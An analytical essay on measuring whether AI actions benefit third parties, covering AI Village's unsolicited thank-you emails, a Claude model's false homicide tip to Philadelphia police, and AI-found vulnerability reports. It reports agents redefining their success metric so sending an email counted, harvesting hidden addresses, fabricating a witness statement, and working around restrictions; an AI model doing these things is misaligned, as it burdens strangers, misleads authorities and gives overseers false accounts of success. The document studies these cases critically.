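# Measuring whether an AI's help to third parties actually helped them

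## Who counts as a third party and what it means to have helped one

AI systems increasingly affect people who do not use them. Software agents report flaws to the maintainers of open-source code, hospital programs warn doctors about patients, classifiers take down posts on social platforms, and agents with email accounts write to strangers. The organisations that run these systems mostly present such actions as help. Whether an action helped depends on what later happened to the people it affected. This is hard to find out because those people usually have no account with the developer and may not know that an AI was involved.

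A *third party* is someone affected by an AI's action who neither used the system nor asked for the action. The term covers a wide range of situations. For example, a maintainer of free software, often a volunteer, reads a bug report that an AI agent wrote. A program scores a hospital patient's records and alerts her doctor. A platform's classifier removes a photograph that a man posted. A woman whose email address is on an old web page gets an email from an AI agent she has never heard of.

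Of the four, the maintainer chose the most. She published the code, and many projects also publish an address for security reports, so she invited reports of this kind, though not this one or any set number of them. The patient agreed to treatment, but the hospital chose the alert software, and quite possibly nobody told her about it. The man accepted terms of service that allow moderation, and he uses the platform but not the classifier. The woman chose only to have an address that a machine could find.

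*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) offers a scale for such differences, adapted from a 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are informedness (whether the person knows enough to decide), consent (whether she can agree or refuse) and agency (whether she can shape what happens). The maintainer can have all three, since she may write the rules for reporting or close the channel. The patient may not have even the first. The man learns of the classifier when it acts on him and can refuse it only by leaving, much like a volunteer moderator interviewed for the paper, who could either quit her community or let AI companies train on her data. The twelve people interviewed mostly worried about supplying data to AI systems, not about receiving messages from them, so applying the scale here stretches it a little.

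Their term "secondary stakeholder" covers people whom a firm's decisions influence but who have no formal contract with it. That definition would exclude the man with the missing photograph, because he has a contract with the platform. Whether someone is a "third party" therefore depends on use and request, regardless of what they may have signed.

The *recipient* of the AI's message or alert is often not the person it is meant to help. An *outcome* is what finally happens to that person, and a *proxy* is something easier to count that stands in for the outcome.

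| Action | Recipient | Whom it is meant to help | Outcome | Usual proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Maintainer | People who run the software | An attack that fails or never comes | Reports accepted |
| Patient alert | Doctor | Patient | Survival, fewer complications | Alerts answered |
| Post removal | The poster, who gets a notice | People who would have seen the post | Harm they were spared, less the loss to a poster wrongly silenced | Posts removed, appeals upheld |
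| Agent's email | Stranger | The same stranger | Whatever the email was supposed to improve | Replies, thanks |

A proxy is worth counting only as far as it moves with the outcome, and that needs checking case by case.

### Why the usual measures stop at the user

Developers mostly judge helpfulness by user ratings, task completion, and usage logs. Suppose a user tells an agent to email a hundred website owners to warn them about a flaw. The user can rate how well the agent wrote the emails, the task is complete when they are sent, and the log ends with the mail server's confirmation. None of these measures shows whether an owner patched her site or spent an afternoon working out whether the email was a scam. Even if she replies, her reply goes to whoever owns the mailbox. There is no *feedback loop*, meaning a way for the developer to learn what happened and change the system in response.

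The gap starts with how developers build assistants. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "single-user assumption". The standard conversation format gives human input a single "user" role, training rewards the response that suits that user, and methods that learn from people's preferences commonly reduce the feedback to one score. None of these steps includes a way for anyone else to judge the response.

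Their review also gives an idea of what researchers have looked for. They kept 58 studies from 4,086 database records and some additional searching. To qualify, a study had to connect an assistant's involvement of other people to an identifiable risk, whether observed or only argued for. Studies chosen this way can show what kinds of harm third parties may suffer but not how often harm occurs, and the criteria did not require any of them to include people who came out better off.

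Systems built for institutions have a version of the same problem. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) distinguish the users of such tools (judges, doctors, teachers and caseworkers) from the "decision subjects", who can only respond to, appeal or contest the decisions. They write that most of the tools are tested for predictive accuracy, with no accountability for results, and that some predict well but still fail to improve anyone's health, schooling or employment. For example, an accurate alert may not help a patient whom the doctor was already treating.

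### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and both documents have something to say about outsiders.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, reserves the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on the model, and users. Helpfulness typically means helpfulness to principals, but other people's interests still carry weight. A Claude model negotiating on someone's behalf should be honest and considerate to the other side without representing it. When a client's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, the model should act like a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect others. What the model does unasked has to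 meet a higher standard than what it does on instruction. This higher standard is most relevant to the woman with the old web page and to the unprompted thank-you emails that some agents have sent.

The constitution also lists considerations for weighing a possible harm, including whether the affected person consented and the model's "counterfactual impact". For example, passing on information that anyone can find adds little harm. The same discount ought to apply to help, because a warning that would have arrived anyway adds little benefit.

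OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. It explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need judgement where their instructions run out. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and the value of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a rule that GPT should treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. This matters to strangers because an email sent in what a model takes for an exercise may reach a real inbox. Mowshowitz regrets that controlling side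 effects is now a "user-level" principle, which a user can explicitly override. That may change little in practice, but it lets a user waive the default when someone else would bear the side effect.

Neither company claims that its models fully live up to its document. These norms guide decisions based on what the model can foresee at the time, so a model could follow all of them and still send a warning that helped nobody.

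### Benefit as a difference between two outcomes

To say that an action helped someone is to compare two courses of events. Let Y be a person's outcome on some scale where higher is better, and let the index *i* run over everyone the action affects:

**Benefit = Σᵢ [ Yᵢ(AI acted) − Yᵢ(AI did not act) ]**

The second term is the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened to the same people if the AI had not acted. Nobody can observe both terms for the same person. If a maintainer fixes a flaw on Tuesday after an AI reports it, nobody can observe whether another researcher would have reported it on Wednesday. Comparing the same person before and after the AI acts does not solve this problem. For example, alerts tend to go off when patients are at their worst, and many of those patients improve with or without an alert.

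A developer can sometimes estimate the warning's average benefit. If chance decides who gets the warning, the two groups otherwise differ only by luck, so the difference between their average outcomes is an estimate of that benefit. The comparison does not show which individuals were better off because of the warning.

"Did not act" also needs defining, because something else usually happens when the AI does nothing. Liu and colleagues take up the idea of a "bureaucratic counterfactual". Without a predictive model, a housing agency would keep handing out vouchers by priority category, and a judge would decide on pretrial release at her own discretion. The fair comparison is with those practices. The alternative may be another researcher or scanning tool for the bug report, a nurse on her rounds for the patient, and a human moderator for the photograph, while there is probably none for the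 stranger's email.

The sum covers everyone affected because actions have *spillovers*, effects on people other than those they were aimed at. Spillovers can be good, as when a fix in a widely used code library protects people who have never heard of the library. They can also be bad. A doctor who hurries to one patient is unavailable to others, and an attacker who finds one site patched may try another. If the attacker does move on, a developer that checks only the sites it warned would wrongly count the attack as prevented.

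An evaluation should also subtract the harms of unwanted attention from Y(AI acted). The recipient spends minutes reading the message, perhaps longer checking that it is genuine, and may worry. If the message turns out to be worthless, she is likely to read the next one less carefully, even though it may come from someone else and be right. These harms affect nearly everyone who opens a message, while usually only a few people benefit.

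### From message to outcome

An AI's message has to pass through several stages before it does any good:

1. **Sent.** The system issues the message.
2. **Received.** The recipient reads it. A mail server's acceptance is not enough.
3. **Acted on.** The recipient does something because of it.
4. **Outcome changed.** The affected person ends up somewhere other than where she would have been.

Removing a post skips the middle of the chain, since the removal takes effect whether or not anyone reads the notice.

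Liu and colleagues describe three programmes that used data to guide staff, and they differ in whether the help was acted on and whether it improved outcomes. In a large pilot study, researchers gave a random selection of caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment scheme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak or no effects on students, but this doesn't show which step failed. At Georgia State University, staff did act on the data, and a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising found that graduation rose by 7 percentage points.

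In an invented example, an agent warns 100 website owners about a security flaw in their sites. Eighty of them spend 15 minutes each reading the warning, and 40 of those repair the flaw. Attackers later try the flaw on 10 of the repaired sites and fail. But 8 of those 10 owners would have repaired the flaw in time anyway, because a routine update was due or someone else would have told them.

The warnings averted two attacks and took 20 hours of strangers' time. A developer who counted warnings would report 100, one who counted repairs would report 40, and one who counted failed attacks, which seem like a measure of outcomes, would report 10. We know the true figure is 2 only because the example is invented. In a real case, no one could tell which 8 of the 10 attacks would have failed without the warnings. A comparison group of 100 similar owners whom the agent did not warn would have about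 two more successful attacks, a difference so small that chance could easily produce it or hide it.

Averting two attacks is worth 20 hours if cleaning up after each one would take an owner more than 10 hours. If each cleanup takes 50 hours, the warnings saved owners 100 hours and took up 20. If each takes 5, the warnings saved only 10 hours, and the agent left website owners as a group slightly worse off despite the 40 repairs. This calculation leaves out the time spent on the repairs, which for owners who would have made them later is mostly work done sooner. It also leaves out effects on other people. If both attackers moved on to other sites, the warnings prevented no attacks on balance. If the attackers had meant to infect the sites' visitors and gave up, the warnings protected many more people than the two owners.

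### The person who benefits and objects

Suppose one of the two owners whose sites escaped learns everything that happened and is annoyed. She did not want a machine probing her site or writing to her, and would rather have taken the risk. Did the agent help her?

By the formula, the AI helped her if Y counts only attacks. One could subtract her annoyance from Y, as with the 15 minutes, and she would probably still come out ahead. That treats her objection as a matter of degree, but she may mean that the decision was hers to make. A larger benefit would not answer that objection, and a benefit to somebody else would answer it even less. According to a passage of OpenAI's Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. OpenAI wrote that mainly with users and developers in mind, who, unlike a stranger, can at least correct the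 model.

It seems better to keep two entries. The first records what happened to the person the agent contacted compared with what would have happened otherwise, and by that measure the agent helped her. The second records whether the agent was entitled to contact her. A developer should report objections alongside benefits rather than subtract them. Askell and colleagues likewise list consent separately from severity and counterfactual impact. An owner can also approve of the contact and gain nothing from it, as when she replies with warm thanks but her routine update was already due the next morning.

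The agent can look for a preference the owner has already stated, such as a page with an address for reporting security flaws or a note that she wants no automated mail. Asking her permission first would not solve the problem, because the request would itself be an unrequested email.

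## Single incidents of unrequested help from AI agents

In the last days of 2025, a group of AI agents sent unrequested emails to well over a hundred strangers, mostly to thank them for their work. The agents were part of AI Village, a project the non-profit Sage started in April 2025. Sage gives language models computers, email accounts and a shared group chat, sets them a goal, and publishes what they do. By December the project had ten agents.

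### The week of 22 December

On Monday 22 December, Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, posted the week's goal, which was for the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of humans. He specified that an act counted only if the agent got confirmation that the person appreciated it. *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), AI Digest's own page about the week, includes his full message.

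The agents divided up the work within minutes, with Claude Opus 4.5 writing to open-source software maintainers and Claude Haiku 4.5 to people in the AI community. By the end of the day, Opus had sent 11 thank-you emails and Haiku had sent 24. The agents confirmed that an email had gone out by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then finding the email in the Sent folder, a procedure they called "Law M". They then recorded the act as done.

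A few people replied overnight, but most did not. Binksmith pointed out a technical problem, and another person gave detailed feedback. On Tuesday Claude Sonnet went on to write to 14 craft bloggers. On Wednesday Haiku wrote to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, and the tally reached 118. Meanwhile, Opus had found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals the author's email address, even if the author has hidden it on their profile. On Christmas Day Haiku wrote to Geoffrey Hinton and other famous AI researchers, and the tally reached 157.

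The agents received one confirmed warm reply, for a score of 1 under Binksmith's rule. It came from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, who wrote about her chair-caning business.

The agents replaced a rule based on whether the recipient appreciated the help with one based on whether an email had been sent. The new rule was easier to meet, because an agent can send an email whenever it likes but appreciation depends on a stranger. Nothing in the set-up stopped the agents from scoring themselves. One of GPT-5.2's emails, to the teaching non-profit The Carpentries, had "no reply needed" in its subject line, which was considerate but also excused the recipient from giving the confirmation the agent needed.

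The original rule was also flawed, because it added a point for each person who was pleased and subtracted nothing for each person who was annoyed. Emailing more strangers could therefore raise the score but never lower it, and an agent that followed the rule faithfully might have sent just as many emails.

### Who stopped the emails

Most of this account comes from a summary that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the project's page, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. According to the summary, the agents changed course after two complaints. One was from Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, who wrote "Stop." The other was from Dan Abramov, a well-known programmer, who wrote that spamming people "is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed the matter.

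The order of events is doubtful. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed part of Christmas Day from the project's logs. Opus emailed van Rossum at 10:28 a.m. Pacific time (18:28 UTC). The summary, which seems to use UTC, puts his complaint at 18:10, before Opus sent the email. In the logs, Opus then spends several minutes on an email to Rob Pike, a designer of the Go programming language, sends it at 10:43, and starts looking for a fourth recipient. The summary also quotes an agent saying that the two complaints validate "Adam's new policy", but Binksmith did not announce that policy until the 26th. The agents probably read the complaints on the 26th, when Sage was already stepping in.

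The new policy barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. About half an hour later, Binksmith also barred them from commenting or proposing changes on GitHub, because some had begun preparing unrequested contributions there. The agents then wrote a guide to "consent-centric" kindness and built a web form where people could ask for help.

Complaints to an agent's inbox are a much weaker safeguard if the agent keeps writing until a human intervenes, so it matters who stopped the emails. In a public reply to Willison, Binksmith attributed the change to Pike's "strong negative experience" and a reception more negative than Sage had predicted, without mentioning Abramov or van Rossum. Pike had posted the email on the social network Bluesky with an obscene reply, saying he could not remember when he had last been so angry. The summary does not mention Pike.

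### Sage's case and the case against it

In his defence, quoted by Willison, Binksmith said that Sage wants to know how well agents do real tasks, such as running a merchandise shop or organising an event, and that agents need some way of reaching people to do them. He thought the emails had wasted very little time. He also told critics that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important", which Hawking quotes with some sarcasm in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*.

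He is probably right about the time. If 157 people each spent two minutes on an email, the total is a little over five hours. The email to Pike also stated plainly that it came from an AI system and linked to the project, so Pike did not have to work out what it was.

The recipients mostly objected to something other than the minutes they lost. Pike objected to getting thanks from a machine whose makers, in his view, are damaging the planet and society. Abramov objected to the name "kindness". Willison objects that the recipients had nothing to do with the experiment, and that a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He would object even if every email were accurate. In November the project had published a post about some 300 emails that its Claude agents had sent to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, and the agents had made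 up most of the addresses. Willison thought the post's focus on mistakes missed the point, which was that nobody had reviewed the emails before they went out. Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have changed the instructions then.

Sage's argument supports running the experiment, but it does not show that the emails helped their recipients. Any lessons from the week benefited Sage and those who follow its work, while the recipients lost time and were annoyed. Sage could have asked for volunteers willing to hear from agents, which would have answered most of the objections. But it would not then have seen whom the agents choose to write to when left alone, which was one of the more informative results.

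### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second incident began as a test. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police about open homicide cases. The model filled in the form and submitted it at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Its message was worded as an offer to help, although the test was not meant to help anyone.

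Claude told Philadelphia police that it might have information about a homicide and said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", naming the street given on the web page. Anthropic itself noted that the site did not describe a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company as saying that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A person would see that a false witness statement is destructive. The model either did not class it that way or did not treat the page as real, and the published details do not show which. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude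 AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviours it disclosed that day as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because no restriction was blocking the model.

The agent's tip to the police went to spam and was never forwarded to homicide investigators. The police did not explain why it went to spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the case with incidents that had "minimal real-world impact", and the police records support that description. But the impact was minimal because of the spam filter, which was not one of Anthropic's precautions. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or a family might have heard that there was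 a new lead.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was mainly in detection, most likely because nothing prompted anyone to look. The police had not seen the tip, so they could not complain. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic came across it in its own test logs.

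During those weeks, Anthropic was searching its logs for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated 9 September, describes the search. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found no further case as severe as the four break-ins already known. It is unclear whether the July transcript was in that collection. If it was, a reviewer looking for break-ins could easily have passed over it, because it showed Claude typing a polite paragraph into a public form.

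Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic switched off live web access for its internal evaluations after the discovery. Anthropic also said it was changing its training.

### How the news reached the developers

Sage found out within about a day because some recipients were angry and one of them had a large audience. Anthropic found out from its own records after ten weeks. Those records included what the model had typed but not what happened to it afterward, so someone had to ask the police, who searched the site's tip records and found the submission marked as spam.

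In other cases it is hard to say who would find out whether the help was useful. In 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails he had received that month in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, calling them "vaguely coherent". The first sender introduced itself as an autonomous Claude instance. It said it had a rented server, a mail server it had set up itself, and a digital wallet holding $4.75, which it had 24 hours to bring up to $10. If that is true, a reply from Schneier would have gone to a machine that might not exist the following week. Anthropic made the model, but an unnamed operator was running it. People also confused the model's maker with its operator at Christmas, when Willison saw readers blaming Anthropic for emails signed "Claude Opus 4.5", although the company had no part in Sage's experiment.

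Public documents about agents have little to offer people on the receiving end. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 of them, 46 research papers and 17 other items such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. For each document they recorded whether a reader could clearly see various functions of the system:

| Function | Clearly visible, out of 63 |
|---|---|
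| Traces of what the agent did | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
| A pause or check before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair an effect | 2 |
| A way to contest an action and get a review or remedy | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo found only one document that clearly described a way to contest an action. It was a general paper on designing AI that people can challenge and did not cover an agent. Another 28 documents had partial signs of such a process, such as a mention of feedback with no account of who reviews it.

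The researchers picked documents rich in technical detail, so the sample does not represent agents in general, and one person did the main coding with no second coder. They measured only what the public can see, and a company may have a complaints process that it does not write about. A research paper on how an agent edits code also has little reason to describe one. The 17 other documents are the fairer test, though a small sample. Of these, 9 had clear traces and 1 had a clear way to contest.

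Both incidents were logged. Sage's published logs were detailed enough for an outsider to reconstruct an email minute by minute, and Anthropic had the transcript of the tip all along. But a log only helps third parties if they know that an AI acted on them and can reach someone who can correct it. Pike knew from the email that an AI had sent it, while the police had a message that claimed to come from a witness.

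### What a single incident can prove

A single incident can prove that a failure happens, and a well-documented one can also show how. The Christmas 2025 logs show that agents told to count only confirmed appreciation can fail to do so, and they show the step at which the count went wrong. The tip likewise proves that a list of prohibitions can leave out the action that matters.

The counterfactual is also unusually clear in these incidents, since nobody else was about to send those emails. If the agents hadn't sent them, Pike would not have been angry and Caning Canada would not have replied warmly.

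The replies are not enough to estimate how often agents please or annoy people. If each of the 157 acts reached a different person, one recipient is known to have been pleased, three are known to have objected, and the reactions of the other 153 are unknown. The share of recipients who were pleased could be anywhere from 0.6%, if all 153 were annoyed, to 98%, if all 153 were pleased. The three-to-one ratio of objections to thanks may not hold for all recipients, since the people who replied may differ from those who did not.

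Incidents that become public almost certainly differ from those that don't. All three known objectors are prominent programmers. Pike's post set off discussions on two programming forums and an article in the technology press, whereas a craft blogger who felt the same way would probably have deleted the email. Fame also affects whom agents write to. Schneier guesses that the models' training data marks him as a person to contact about security problems, and the agents in AI Village looked for famous people. Published accounts of agents writing to strangers are therefore mostly about famous people. Small benefits are even less likely to be reported, because people don't write articles about emails they were mildly pleased to get.

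A developer's logs don't have this distortion, because they include messages to people who never respond. Anthropic could in principle count how many forms its models submitted in a given month, if it knew what to search for. That would give a rate of actions, but their effects would still be unknown until someone asked a random sample of the recipients.

A developer need not wait for a rate before acting. It was reasonable for Sage to end the emails after a few complaints, since it lost little by stopping and the people the emails burdened had never agreed to take part. But Sage could not learn from a few complaints whether a more careful version, with fewer emails and a human checking each one, would help people. That evidence has to come from recipients who judge every message they get, good or bad, as the maintainers of the download tool curl do with AI-written bug reports.

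## Maintainers' verdicts on AI security reports

Maintainers of many open-source projects judge every security report they receive, so their records can show what share of the reports were useful. Nobody could work out that share for AI Village's emails, because few recipients replied. Maintainers also know the code better than the AI's developer does.

### From suspected flaw to public advisory

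A *vulnerability* is a bug that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner does not want, such as leak data or run the attacker's code. Announcing one lets users protect themselves but also tells attackers where to look. The usual compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix the flaw before the public hears of it. It has six steps:

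1. **Candidate.** A person or program notices something that may be a vulnerability, such as an input that crashes the software.
2. **Triage.** Someone reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and rates its severity as low, medium, high or critical.
3. **Private report.** The finder sends the maintainers a description, ideally with a small program that triggers the flaw and a proposed fix.
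4. **Acknowledgement.** The maintainers reply, and then do their own triage.
5. **Patch.** They write a fix and release it.
6. **Public advisory.** They publish a notice of the flaw, usually with a number from the international CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) or as a GitHub Security Advisory.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers 90 days to act on a report, so they can't put it off indefinitely. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, the deadline will be 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic also promises to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them.

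### Anthropic's count at each step

Anthropic uses its Claude models, mainly Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows how many findings had reached each step by 2 November. The table compares these numbers with those on the May dashboard.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
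| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after that review | 467 (27.1% of those judged real) | 1,862 (31.0%) |
| Reported directly, without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 (90.9% of reports) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4%) |

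Anthropic also describes the 5,087 flaws as "disclosed". In a post to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out that the term here means reported to maintainers, not made public.

The 94.2% is the "true positive" rate. Six security firms reproduce each finding and decide whether the bug is real before the maintainers have seen it, so the rate includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs the maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because the faulty code almost never runs. Anthropic calls the rate only "one proxy for impact" and considers patches more reliable, though slow to appear. The rate also can't be applied to the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to findings rated high or critical, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample.

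The rate also doesn't apply to most of the reports maintainers receive, because about 63% went to them directly, without the outside review. Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. In May it labelled such reports as sent to maintainers "at their request". The November label omits those words, and the accompanying text mentions requests as only one of the occasions for a direct report. Anthropic's policy still says that a human researcher has "generally" confirmed a reported finding, which is hard to reconcile with the 63% figure unless Anthropic's own staff check the direct reports.

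"Acknowledged" means the maintainer responded, so a reply rejecting the bug would count. The share of reports acknowledged fell from 91% to 71% in under six months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) points to the growing number of security reports maintainers receive. Another likely cause is that maintainers who ask for a report tend to answer it, and a smaller share of the later reports may have been requested.

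A flaw counts as "patched" if maintainers released a fix after Anthropic sent the report, even if the report didn't prompt the fix or users haven't installed it. The dashboard also lists 733 CVE numbers and GitHub advisories. That is more than the number of patched flaws because a flaw can have both, and can have either before anyone fixes it.

The May and November figures are only roughly comparable. The May figures cover Mythos Preview alone, while the November figures cover all Claude models. In November, Anthropic also lowered its totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledgements, mainly because many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its own other findings. This made the count of flaws more accurate, but the figures no longer reflect the work maintainers presumably had to do reading the duplicates before anyone identified them.

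### A ledger of sealed findings

A developer that grades its own help can publish the successes and omit the rest. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder by using a *hash*, a short string calculated from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from its hash.

For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic writes a document with the technical details, Claude's severity rating and any rating from an outside firm. It first publishes only the document's hash. When the private disclosure period ends, it normally publishes the document too, so anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. If Claude rates a flaw critical and the maintainer later calls it trivial, Anthropic cannot lower Claude's rating undetected, because the document would no longer match the published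 hash. Anthropic also never removes a hash, so the hash of a withdrawn finding stays public.

Anthropic decides which findings go in the ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November, about a fifth of the number of candidates. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see a hash and a date but not what was wrong with it. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash, so anyone who wants proof of timing has to keep copies of the ledger. A matching hash proves that a rating has not changed since Anthropic sealed it, but not that the rating was right.

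### How severe the flaws are

Severity ratings matter because maintainers who cannot fix everything start with the worst problems. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared the ratings in the ledger in late August. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings.

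The outside firms' severity ratings were closer to Claude's but also lower overall. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its wider programme of using Mythos Preview to find flaws, gives results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly always from the firms, judged 1,587 of them real and rated 1,094 of those (69%) high or critical. These were not the same findings as Garrity's, so the difference between 69% and 56% may not mean much.

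A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, so Garrity's comparison leaves out most findings that maintainers dismissed, fixed quietly or never got round to. Adding the dismissed ones would probably widen the gap. Maintainers know how people use their software, which is a good reason to prefer their ratings, but they also have an incentive to rate severity low. A high rating alarms users, and from January it will also shorten the deadline for a fix from 45 days to 30, since Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity.

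In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) also found totals that did not agree. In June, he counted 27 fixed flaws in the ledger when Anthropic was citing 88 advisories. By late August, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202. He suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger partly with AI and checked it too little. Some of the gap may also arise because Anthropic withholds details for a while after a patch, so the ledger can lag behind the fixes.

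His doubts about the true positive rate are less convincing. He noted that the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the bug was already known or when an edit gives the document a new hash. Even if all 245 withdrawn entries had been false alarms, they would have made up 9% of the ledger.

VulnCheck gains when people distrust free sources of vulnerability data, and the August post ends by inviting readers to try the company's product. But anyone can repeat Garrity's counts from the public ledger, and Anthropic has at least as much to gain from a flattering picture of its models.

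### Why so few patches

Bruce Schneier, who had published the emails from AI agents, criticized Anthropic's May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that there was "something fishy about the data". He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

Anthropic had explained in the update that most of the 90 days were still left. It also said that some projects fix flaws without an advisory, so it has to search for those fixes with Claude and probably misses some. It admitted that its reports were adding to the load on maintainers who already had too many reports, which it called a "genuine problem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

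The deadline no longer explains much, because by 2 November all 1,596 reports from May were more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the flaws reported in May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known fix. The share could be lower, since some of the May reports were probably among the duplicates that Anthropic later removed, but Anthropic has not published how many.

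That leaves quiet fixes and overload. Maintainers may also not think many of these bugs are worth fixing soon, a possibility Anthropic did not list. The May figures fit this explanation, since maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical (14%) but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Overloaded maintainers would also fix the most serious bugs first, so these figures can't distinguish overload from indifference. Anthropic's statement that a serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch can't distinguish them either if the average covers only patched bugs.

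Publishing details of thousands of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and the ledger allows some checking later, which partly answers Schneier's complaint about secrecy. Until then, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word for most of the counts.

### What curl's maintainers found

The maintainers of the download tool curl publish their verdicts on security reports. Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. A small security team judges each report, and since 26 October 2026 it has dealt with low- and medium-severity flaws in public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone who disagrees with a rating to argue.

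The *confirmed rate* is the share of security reports that maintainers accept as real vulnerabilities. At curl, it fell from above 15% in the years before 2025 to below 5% in 2025, as people submitted AI-written reports that nobody had checked. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts Stenberg's favourite example, a report that described an attack on a function that did not exist in curl and included a faked debugging session.

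curl had been paying between $500 and $10,000 for a confirmed flaw. It stopped at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to a different website, then moved back on 1 March, still without the money. From then on the reports were much better. By April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the confirmed rate at 15 to 16%, with reports arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Twice the reports at three times the rate means roughly six times as many confirmed flaws per month, an increase that the rate alone would not reveal.

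Better AI tools and the end of the payments could both have raised the rate. Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had seen the same change, and people from more than two dozen projects said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. curl's decision to stop paying could not have improved the reports those projects received, so better tools were probably a large part of the cause. The poll was informal, though, and projects that had noticed no change had less reason to answer.

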